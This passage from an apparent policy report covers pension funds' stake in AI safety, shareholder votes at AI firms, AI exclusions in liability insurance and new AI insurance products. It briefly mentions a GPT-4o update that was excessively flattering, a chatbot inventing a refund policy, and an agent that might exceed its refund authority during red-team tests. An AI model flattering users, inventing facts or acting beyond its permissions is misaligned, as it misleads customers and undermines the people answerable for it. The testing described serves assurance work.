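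The last row shows that the incentive can easily disappear. A fund that has invested heavily in AI may profit from the shortcut even though it also owns shares in some of the companies the shortcut harms.

The fund also has no financial reason to care about harm that falls outside the companies it invests in. If $9 billion of the $15 billion fell on families and public hospitals, the fund would lose $60 million on its other shares and come out $40 million ahead. In the invented hospital case, the insurer, the reinsurer and the developer together paid $22 million of the $100 million in harm. If those were the only listed companies involved, the other $78 million would not affect any pension fund's returns. The fund's members might pay part of it as patients and taxpayers, but nobody judges a fund manager on those costs.

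### How much pension money depends on AI

Seven American technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet (which owns Google), made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index at the end of 2025. A pension fund with 30 percent of its money in that index therefore had about 10 percent of its money in those seven companies, though besides AI they also earn money from phones, advertising and cars.

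Norway's state fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, is worth about $2 trillion. Its head, Nicolai Tangen, said in August 2026 that different things used to go wrong at different companies, but that one thing could now sink many of them, according to Digi.no's *Tangen*. The finance ministry had already asked for an analysis of how concentrated the fund's share index had become, as Norges Bank Investment Management's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) records. The fund then lost more than $160 billion, or 8 percent of its value, in a little over four months, mainly on American companies, according to Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026). A market collapse could cost it 35 percent, according to Meese (2026), in *Er det helt krise om KI-bobla sprekker?*

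Some funds also bought shares in AI developers before the public could. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined a 2025 funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion. Others lend money for data centres. Canada's national pension fund agreed in 2025 to lend C$225 million for one in Ontario, and Pimco, which manages bonds for many pension funds, bought most of a $27 billion debt issue for Meta's data centre in Louisiana. The total is hard to establish because private funds hold much of this debt.

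None of these figures measures what an AI accident would cost. AI shares could fall by half without an accident, because customers bought less than investors had hoped. A fund that mainly fears this kind of loss may want developers to release products faster.

An accident could still lower share prices by turning the public against AI, as Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power. Suppose that AI companies make up 15 percent of a $2 trillion fund and lose a third of their value after a disaster. The fund would lose $100 billion, far more than its part of the $15 billion in direct damage in the earlier example. The risk of a backlash against the AI industry may therefore give pension funds a stronger financial reason to want safety than the direct harm to victims does.

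### How shareholders have voted on AI

Shareholders of an American company can propose a resolution for a vote at its annual meeting. The result is usually advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority.

| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Who filed it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | A report on how it uses AI and its ethical rules | AFL-CIO, a federation of unions | 37.5% |
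| Microsoft, 2024 | A report on the risks of how it gets data for AI | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | About 36% |
| Amazon, 2026 | A report on whether data centres endanger its climate targets | Climate-focused investors | 18.4% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on its oversight of data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on the risks of how it gets data for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.2% |
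| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on misinformation made with AI | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A formal duty for the board's audit committee to oversee AI | A shareholder group acting for a Canadian church's pension plan | 3.7% |

Norway's fund and the British fund manager Legal & General both voted for the Apple proposal. In late 2025 the Norwegian fund also said it would support a proposal asking Microsoft to report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. But nothing in the table would have required a company to delay a dangerous model or improve its security.

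Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The 2026 drop is probably due more to which proposals were put to a vote than to shareholders changing their minds, because proposals resubmitted in 2026 got about as much support as in 2025. The AI data proposal got roughly 12 percent at Alphabet and 10 percent at Meta in both years, and support for the proposal on Amazon's climate targets fell only from 20.1 to 18.4 percent.

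### Founders' votes and limits on proposals

Investors can defeat a board when every share carries one vote. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund that owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board after criticising its climate strategy. California's two largest public pension funds and New York State's fund supported the hedge fund.

That would not work at Alphabet or Meta, where the founders hold special shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52.7 percent of the votes at Alphabet, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent at Meta.

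The same analysis estimates how Alphabet's other shareholders voted by assuming that everyone with ten-vote shares sided with the board. On that assumption, 96 percent of the remaining votes supported giving every share one vote. Support for the proposal on AI data rises from 12 percent of all votes to 38 percent of the remaining votes, and support for the one on misinformation rises from 9 percent to 29 percent. The overall results therefore considerably understate other shareholders' concern about AI, but the AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes, because most outside votes opposed each one. Amazon has no ten-vote shares, and its most popular AI proposal still got less than a fifth of the vote.

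Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. A company may drop a proposal that got less than 5 percent of the vote if shareholders have voted on it once recently, less than 15 percent if they have voted twice, or less than 25 percent if they have voted three or more times. The AI data proposal at Alphabet fell short of 15 percent after two votes, so Alphabet could leave it off the 2027 ballot. To reach 15 percent, supporters would have needed about 47 percent of the outside vote. To reach 25 percent after a third vote, they would need about 78 percent.

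American regulators have also made exclusion easier. A company that wanted to leave out a proposal used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether it would object. The staff largely withdrew from this process for the 2026 season, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Alphabet and Meta hardly used the new freedom. Across the American market, shareholders voted on 334 proposals in the season that ended in June 2026, down from 627 two seasons earlier, according to *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* by McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues.

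### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares that carry almost no votes, according to Anthropic (2026).

The public can buy only Anthropic's Class A shares, which together carry 49.9 percent of the vote. A single Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1 percent. A pension fund with 1 percent of the Class A shares therefore has about half a percent of the vote. The prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its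 votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses if the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The founders' share also carries no right to profits, so they can give away most of their wealth and still keep control. Each of them owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Until they do, their wealth depends on one company in a way that a pension fund's does not.

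The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share, Class T, which lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the founders' share decides the other three seats. The trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, choose their own successors and have no financial stake through the trust's share. The trust could demand precautions that cost shareholders money, which makes it a more plausible source of pressure than any pension fund. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees were chosen for AI safety and thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

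OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026 but now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, a non-profit foundation had the power to appoint the company's directors. Even at Anthropic, a fund that first bought shares at the listing must hold at least $25,000 of them for a year before it can file a shareholder proposal.

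### Whether a fund would want more caution

Diversified funds also profit when AI improves quickly. Suppose the early release in the first example lets other companies use the model sooner and earn an extra $20 billion. The fund with 1 percent of everything would then gain $150 million overall and would have a financial reason to favor the shortcut. Tangen says much of the Norwegian fund's profit in recent years has come from the big technology companies.

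A small chance of a very large disaster can reverse the result of this calculation. If the shortcut also added a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping $50 trillion off the value of the world's companies, the fund's expected loss would rise by $500 million. The fund could not avoid that loss by diversifying, because almost all investments would fall together. But this would affect its managers' decisions only if they believed the estimate. Many funds also judge managers against a market index, so a manager whose portfolio fell as much as the index would not be counted as underperforming.

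A universal owner has less reason than a founder to care which developer wins. If the developer's extra $10 billion came entirely from rivals that the fund also owned, the fund would gain nothing from the shortcut and would lose the full $150 million. It might then want all the developers to slow down together, but asking them to do so could be illegal. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in rival coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. A judge let most of the case go ahead in 2025.

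Limited liability weakens ordinary shareholders' interest in safety more than a universal owner's. Suppose a fund has $10 billion in a developer that causes $1 trillion of damage and goes bankrupt. The fund can lose no more than $10 billion on those shares. But if half the damage falls on other companies and the fund owns 1 percent of them, it loses another $5 billion, and the developer's bankruptcy does not limit that loss. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

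The law does little to help universal owners. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's directors for ignoring the harm Meta did to other companies in its shareholders' portfolios. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that directors owe their duties to investors as shareholders of that company. Meta's board could therefore approve a shortcut that increased Meta's value even if it left most of its shareholders worse off overall.

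American law requires managers of private employers' pension plans to serve their members' financial interests. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas found that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by letting BlackRock's environmental and social goals influence its retirement plan. The universal owner argument does not conflict with this duty in principle, because it is about members' money. A manager who opposed the shortcut in the first example would save the fund $50 million. In practice, though, the manager would have to justify a certain loss on one company by pointing to an uncertain gain on thousands of others.

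### Pressure from investors who cannot sell

A fund that tracks an index has to own the companies in it. *Frykter ikke boblesprekk* (Nag and Gjerde, 2026) reports that Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, thinks the country's fund must take part in both the market's rises and its falls. The fund can exclude companies on ethical grounds, but in November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules. Stoltenberg had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies.

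Selling would do little for safety, because somebody else would buy the shares. The fund would also still own other companies that an accident would damage. A fund that can't sell has more reason to complain, and large funds can do that in private. Norway's fund published its expectations for responsible AI in 2023 and regularly meets the companies it owns. This influence is hard to measure, and the SEC has made using it riskier for the biggest American managers. In February 2025 the agency said that an investor with more than 5 percent of a company might face heavier disclosure rules if it pressed management to change policy. BlackRock and Vanguard then briefly stopped their meetings with companies.

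Pension funds have won more in court. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people, New York State's pension fund and a Colorado fund for police and firefighters led a suit against Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million in 2021, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. Two Michigan pension funds led a similar suit over Alphabet's antitrust problems. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million on compliance and to create a Risk and Compliance Committee on its board, which it later cited as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight.

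These suits don't depend on winning a shareholder vote, so founders' special shares cannot block them in the same way. Anthropic may be more exposed to them than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the interests of people its business affects. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of a listed company's shares sue to enforce that duty, though it gives directors a lot of discretion. But the Boeing suit came only after the crashes, and a shareholder who sues before a danger has caused harm will struggle to show that the directors failed.

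Lenders can act earlier, because a developer has to ask them for money. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $50 billion, and lenders charge an extra quarter of a percentage point unless an outside body tests its models. Refusing the tests would cost the developer $125 million a year, more than enough to justify the $50 million precaution in the earlier insurance example. But pension funds would have to supply so much of the loan that the developer couldn't borrow elsewhere. Lenders also care mostly about being repaid.

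Anthropic is under little immediate pressure of this kind. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, while $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its commitments over a much longer period total roughly $900 billion, so it may need lenders later. OpenAI needs money now, and it lowered its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had expected. EconoTimes reports that it also cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's prospective investors could ask for outside safety tests as well as a lower price.

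## How much AI loss existing insurance policies cover

Many insurers will have to pay for AI failures under policies that never mention AI. This is called silent cover, and it arises because a typical liability policy covers a kind of harm, such as an injury or a libel, whatever technology caused it.

Which policy pays depends on what the victim claims. Two guides for policyholders, Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* and Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, describe the main types:

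- General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. It might pay when a self-driving vehicle injures a pedestrian.
- Errors-and-omissions insurance covers faulty software and bad professional work.
- Cyber insurance covers data breaches, and may pay if an employee pastes customers' records into a chatbot.
- Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against a company's managers. It may pay if shareholders sue because the company exaggerated what its AI could do.
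- Employment practices insurance may pay if a hiring tool discriminates against applicants.

The law firms Jones Day and Fenwick write for policyholders, who gain from a generous reading of these policies. But Chubb, a large insurer, also tells its customers that a single AI incident can trigger several policies, and that disputes arise over which one should pay.

When a clause in dispute has two reasonable meanings, American courts generally choose the one that favours the policyholder, because the insurer wrote the clause. They also read exclusions narrowly and expect the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies.

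### The precedent of silent cyber cover

Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. Lyons (2026) recounts in *Arising Out of AI?* that about twenty years ago they realised ordinary policies might cover hacking losses they had never priced. The best-known dispute came from the 2017 NotPetya attack, which disabled thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" and Western governments blamed Russia's military for the attack. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, finding that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a company that had no part in the conflict. The remaining insurers settled in early 2024.

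Much of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on property policies like Merck's. That helps explain why the loss ratio for cyber insurance, which Trout cites as a sign of health, stayed low in 2017. Insurers responded to NotPetya by excluding cyber losses from their ordinary policies and selling cyber cover separately. Lyons thinks they are now doing the same with AI, but faster.

### The estimate that over 90 percent of exposure is silent

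Trout and colleagues write that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. They take the figure from a fact sheet by Aon, an insurance broker, and do not show how Aon calculated it. Three of the report's authors work for Aon. Both Aon and AIUC, the insurance seller that led the report, would gain business if customers doubted their existing policies.

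It is hard to see how anyone could have measured this share, since the same report suggests that many insurers do not know how much AI risk they hold. The share also depends on whether "exposure" means the number of policies or the most the insurer could have to pay. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 ordinary policies with limits of $1 million each and ten AI policies with limits of $50 million each. Its silent exposure is 99 percent of the total by number of policies, but only two-thirds by maximum payout.

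The rough picture is still believable. Few policies name AI, and the first standard exclusions became available only in January 2026.

### The Verisk exclusions

Most American general liability insurers base their policies on standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In 2025 ISO published optional clauses that insurers can add to a customer's policy to exclude generative AI.

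PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces the three clauses for general liability. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to the separate cover some companies buy for products they have sold and work they have finished, and it excludes bodily injury and property damage.

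PropertyCasualty360 says AI exclusions clarify that general liability insurance was never meant to cover this risk, but it also says that adding one will generally reduce a customer's cover. A policyholder whose older policy lacks the exclusion could cite the second statement in court to argue that the policy must cover AI, because otherwise the exclusion would have nothing to remove.

All three clauses define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. The definition plainly covers ChatGPT, but it is less clear whether it covers the triage system in the invented hospital case. The insurer could argue that a ranking of patients is a response, and the hospital could argue that an ordinary reader would take the definition to mean chatbots and image generators. The question may not matter much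 for a hospital, because malpractice insurance usually covers injuries to patients and these clauses change only general liability policies.

The clauses also don't require the policyholder to have used the AI. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* says content from another company's tool could trigger the exclusion as easily as content from the policyholder's own.

### How far "arising out of" may reach

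Many American courts read "arising out of" to require only some causal connection, which is easier to prove than AI being the main cause. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply when AI is one of several factors contributing to a loss.

Under an AI exclusion, an insurer would have a good argument for refusing a claim if AI misjudged the weight a beam could carry and the beam fell, but a very poor one if AI only priced the job and a worker then dropped a hammer on a passer-by. Some warnings go further than the wording supports. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) suggests that a contractor who used AI for one estimate could find a later claim on the project excluded. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, is quoted in the same article saying, more carefully, that the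 AI work must contribute to the claim.

### Berkley's broader exclusion

In 2025 the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies. (Fiduciary insurance covers the people who run a company's benefit plans.) It excludes claims based on the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity" (National Law Review, *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*). According to the law blog Policyholder Pulse, it also excludes claims over what a company has said about AI and over breaches of AI laws.

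Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. This would clearly include the triage system, and probably a spam filter or a bank's fraud detector. If a fraud detector failed to stop a fraudulent payment and the bank's customers sued its managers, Berkley could try to refuse the claim, even though banks were using such software long before ChatGPT.

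### One false advertisement under each wording

In an invented example, a mattress shop asks a chatbot to write an advertisement. The chatbot invents a claim that a rival's mattresses contain a banned chemical, and the shop publishes it without checking. The rival sues and wins $3 million. The shop has a general liability policy with a $1 million limit and an umbrella policy, which pays up to another $5 million once the first policy runs out. Leaving aside legal fees and the deductible, the result depends on the exclusion:

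| AI exclusion in the shop's insurance | Insurers pay | Shop pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $0 |
| CG 40 47, with a matching exclusion in the umbrella policy | $0 | $3 million |
| CG 40 48, with a matching exclusion in the umbrella policy | $0 | $3 million |
| An exclusion in the umbrella policy only | $1 million | $2 million |
| CG 35 08 only | $3 million | $0 |
| Berkley's exclusion in the directors' policy only | $3 million | $0 |

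CG 35 08 doesn't affect the shop's claim because it concerns injuries and damage from products. Berkley's exclusion doesn't affect it either, because the shop is claiming on its general liability insurance. If the shop had hired an advertising agency and the rival had sued the agency too, Berkley's exclusion in the agency's errors-and-omissions policy could have left the agency to pay its own share.

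Small changes in the facts would make the case harder. Suppose an employee made up the chemical and used the chatbot only to correct the grammar. The rival would have suffered the same harm without AI, so a court might well decide that the claim did not arise out of AI. Or suppose the rival also sued because a salesman told the same lie in the shop. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* notes that an insurer may still have to defend a customer when a lawsuit mixes AI and non-AI claims. The insurer could then have to pay lawyers to fight the whole case, even if it never had to pay for the harm from the advertisement.

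### Filing an exclusion is not the same as using it

American insurers generally file a new clause with each state's regulator before they use it. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

These are records of permission to use a clause. One insurer that files in 49 states can produce 49 of them, and more if it files for several kinds of insurance. Spread over 49 states and the District of Columbia, 2,369 records come to about 47 in each. A record reveals nothing about how many customers have the exclusion, which could be every customer or none. Yet three weeks later Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, cited the same 2,369 records under a headline about policies. (CGL stands for commercial general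 liability.)

Lists of insurers that have "dropped" AI have the same weakness. Rosanes names W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG as having filed exclusions by April. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the insurance agents' association Big “I”, reports data from the research firm Insuraviews that also put Liberty Mutual, Great American and CNA among the top filers. Seven insurers made over 60 percent of the filings. About 40 percent of the exclusions were for umbrella and similar policies, so outcomes like the mattress shop paying $2 million may become fairly common.

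Regulators have rarely objected. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved over 41 percent of the filings by late April and refused less than 1 percent. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* relays a report by The Information that regulators approved more than 80 percent of requests. The first figure is probably lower because it counts many filings that were still undecided, though the two counts may also cover different insurers. When regulators refused, their reasons included overly broad exclusions, missing or inadequate definitions, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

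Nobody appears to have published a count of policies with an AI exclusion. Carrier Management reports that Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO clauses at Verisk, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Big “I” calls a filed clause a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may keep for its riskiest customers. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that a founder of Testudo predicted in 2025 that 95 percent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. Testudo sells AI insurance to companies that lose cover because of these exclusions, and no published evidence supports its prediction.

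Some insurers do use AI exclusions. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one from "an actual policy", without naming the insurer. It excludes any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. That wording may be broader than "arising out of", and could exclude a claim even if the employee used AI only to correct her grammar. But unlike ISO's exclusion, this one applies only if the policyholder used the AI. If the shop's advertising agency had used a chatbot without telling the shop, the shop would have a good argument that its insurer should pay.

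Counting exclusions can also understate how much cover insurers have removed. Fenwick warns that some are rewriting definitions and basic terms, so a policy with no AI exclusion may still not pay for an AI loss. But competition gives insurers a reason to limit their exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Carrier Management that an aggressive exclusion makes a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI.

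### No court has settled what the exclusions mean

No court appears to have ruled on any of these exclusions. McMullin said in July that there had been no leading case, and in December Lyons was still writing about future disputes. McMullin expects the first disputes to be over directors' and errors-and-omissions policies, because many AI lawsuits concern what companies told their shareholders.

Using data from Testudo, Gallagher found that the number of lawsuits involving AI rose 137 percent between 2024 and 2025. But general liability insurance would not have covered many of them, because the standard policy already excludes patent claims and most copyright claims. Patent cases made up 11.9 percent of the total and copyright cases another 11.2 percent.

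Until a court rules on an exclusion, its main effect may be to lower settlements. If the mattress shop's insurer thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning a dispute over a $3 million claim, it might offer $1.2 million. A small company that cannot afford to sue its insurer might accept less.

### Whether exclusions make deployers more careful

An AI exclusion could improve safety by making deployers pay for their own AI failures. In the invented hospital case, it raised the hospital group's loss from $23 million to $43 million. A hospital that expected a loss that large might ask to see a developer's test results, or refuse a contract that let it recover only $2 million.

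The opposite worry is that exclusions take insurers out of the market for AI risk, though they are the institutions best placed to compare AI systems. A hospital group sees only the systems it uses, while its insurer could learn from claims at hundreds of hospitals. Trout and colleagues accept that exclusions correct a mispriced risk, but call them "a market exit, with no clear path to re-entry". An insurer that pays no AI claims will not learn which systems fail, and may be no better at pricing the risk in five years than it is now.

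Replacing silent cover with an exclusion removes little scrutiny today, because insurers do not seem to have been inspecting AI systems closely. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey cited by Trout and colleagues thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey had a mature way of governing AI agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they do not suggest that underwriters were looking closely. An exclusion may still remove the pressure on insurers to start inspecting AI systems.

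The effect of an AI exclusion on deployers probably depends on their size. Suppose a building contractor's AI tool has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $3 million of injuries, and a safer tool that costs an extra $10,000 a year would remove the risk. If the contractor has silent cover (a policy that covers AI harms without mentioning them) with a $10,000 deductible, the safer tool saves it only $100 a year on average. If the policy excludes AI, the safer tool saves a large contractor $30,000 a year, so the contractor buys it. But a small contractor with $500,000 of assets can lose only that amount, so the safer tool would save it $5,000 a year, less than the extra cost, and it keeps the cheaper tool. If that tool then causes the injuries, the injured people recover at most $500,000 instead of $3 million.

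An AI exclusion could even favor companies that keep no logs of their AI use, since insurers would find it harder to deny their claims.

There is little evidence on deployers. In a survey by Gallagher (2026), 63 percent of companies used AI, and fewer than half of those had processes for managing its risks. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. This suggests that companies respond to losses they expect to bear, but neither survey compared companies with and without an exclusion. In another survey they cite, over 90 percent of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, so many companies may simply try to buy back the coverage they have lost.

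A better test would follow similar companies before and after their insurers added an exclusion. Simply comparing companies with and without exclusions could mislead, because insurers may add them to the policies of their riskiest customers. But states approved the clauses at different times, so researchers could compare companies in early-approving and late-approving states, provided insurers there used the clauses. They could check whether companies with exclusions switched to safer AI products, negotiated higher liability caps with developers or had fewer accidents. If these companies mostly carried on as before, or stopped keeping records, the case for exclusions as a safety measure would be weak.

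Insurers may not keep blanket exclusions for long. Insuraviews expects some to restore cover for customers who disclose their AI use and let outsiders audit it. Deployers would then have a reason to keep good records, which their insurers could inspect.

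## Whether new AI insurance policies reward safer systems

Companies that have lost AI cover under their ordinary policies can buy some of it back. Insurers sell this affirmative cover either as an addition to an existing policy, often a cyber policy, or as a separate policy. Trout and colleagues estimate that separate AI policies cover at most $50 million, and think the largest users of AI will want ten to a hundred times as much.

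Such policies can improve safety only if insurers check the right things and give customers something for doing well.

### The products on sale

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold AI insurance since 2018. Its policy covers a seller's guarantee about how well its AI performs. If a company guarantees that its software will catch 95 percent of card fraud and it catches less, Munich Re can pay what the company owes its customers. Most newer policies cover a wider range of losses.

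| Product | Who buys it | What it covers | Who pays the claims | What the seller checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | Companies that sell or use AI | Performance below an agreed level | Munich Re | The system's data, design and test results |
| Armilla | Companies that sell or use AI | Claims and losses from AI errors | Lloyd's of London underwriters, including Chaucer | Test results and how the company manages AI |
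| AIUC | Companies that sell AI agents | Losses the agents cause | Outside insurers | Compliance with AIUC's own standard |
| Testudo | Businesses that use generative AI | Lawsuits over what the AI produces | Lloyd's underwriters | How the business uses AI, compared with past lawsuits |
| Harbor | Banks, insurers and other regulated companies | Losses from AI agents that fail | Harbor, according to its plans | Every agent the company runs, continuously |
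| Google Cloud's insurance programme | Google Cloud customers | Cyber losses and some AI losses | Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re | Cloud security settings |

These descriptions come mostly from the sellers. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Harbor, which launched in October 2026, offers software that blocks an agent's actions when they break the customer's rules, and insures the remaining risk. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor wants to put "its own money" behind that risk. Harbor has raised only $10 million, so it would need another insurer's money to offer limits anywhere near $50 million.

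A check of security settings, like Google Cloud's, probably does little to prevent AI failures. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She found that no standard cybersecurity measure would have helped in 329 of them (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Such measures can verify who is using a system, but not whether its answers are right. Kenneally judged the incidents herself and would gain if insurers wanted new kinds of evidence, but her result is plausible. A second identity check at login, for example, would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from inventing a refund policy.

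### How AIUC tests a system

In 2026 the voice company ElevenLabs announced the first insurance policy for AI voice agents based on AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. ElevenLabs' customers use these agents to answer calls and make sales. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society.

AIUC first helps a company fix whatever falls short of the standard, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard. AIUC then tests the system, and an outside auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba, an auditing firm approved by AIUC, says the auditor reviews the live system's code, settings and logs.

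Suppose a bank wants to insure an agent that answers customers' calls and can refund fees. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written in July 2026 for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises financial regulators, describes how the company's standard would apply to an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The auditor would check that the agent can use only approved payment tools and has a transaction limit, and that the bank records each transaction. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority.

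ElevenLabs' system went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. ElevenLabs credits the results with persuading "leading insurers" to offer the policy. That does not show that a better result would have made the policy cheaper.

AIUC repeats its technical tests and revises the standard every quarter. This is much more frequent than the yearly questionnaire that many cyber insurers use, but an AI model can change between tests. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it about a week later, so a quarterly test would probably have missed it.

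AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that banks should reassess a system after a significant change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions, but could retest only the parts the change affects. This was advice for banks, not a description of AIUC-1. Harbor says it already measures an agent again whenever its model, tools or data change. If it does, it would catch problems that a quarterly test would miss. A company could also avoid some surprises by staying on a fixed version of a model until the developer retires it.

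### What happens after a claim

If a bank's AI agent promises thousands of customers refunds that the bank doesn't offer, the bank may have to honour them and then claim on its insurance. To work out what the insurer owes, its claims adjuster needs to know what each customer asked, what the agent answered, and which documents and tools the agent used. The records that AIUC-1 requires would help with this.

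The adjuster can also compare the system that failed with the one that passed the audit. Trout and colleagues note that an insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim if the customer no longer meets a standard the policy requires. That would give the bank a strong reason to leave its safeguards on after the audit. But if the bank switched them off anyway and couldn't afford the refunds without insurance, its customers could suffer.

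A thorough investigation might include running the same questions through the underlying model without the bank's instructions or documents. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify such an investigation, so insurers may never learn the cause of most small failures.

### Setting a price without past claims

Insurers usually estimate future losses from past ones. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. An insurer can take a year or more to learn from a claim, and in a year agents would go from completing one-hour tasks to completing tasks of about eight hours.

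They would base the price on tests of the current system instead. A *performance evaluation* measures how often the system fails at its ordinary work. *Red teaming*, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, shows how bad a failure could be. *Chaos testing* introduces a fault, such as false data from one agent, to see whether other agents spread it. Trout and colleagues combine the results in a formula:

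Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

*Severity* is the cost of a failure, *probability* is how often one occurs, and *exposure* is how much the customer uses the system. The next three terms raise or lower the price based on the system's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the chance that many customers' systems will fail at once.

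In this invented example, two AI agents each answer 2 million calls a year for a bank, and one fails twice as often as the other.

| Step | Safer agent | Riskier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a failure | $500 | $500 |
| Failures per 10,000 calls | 1 | 2 |
| Expected loss over 2 million calls | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Good system design (× 0.8) | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Financial sector (× 1.5) | $120,000 | $240,000 |
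| Accumulation risk (× 1.25) | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Premium with a 25 percent margin | $200,000 | $400,000 |

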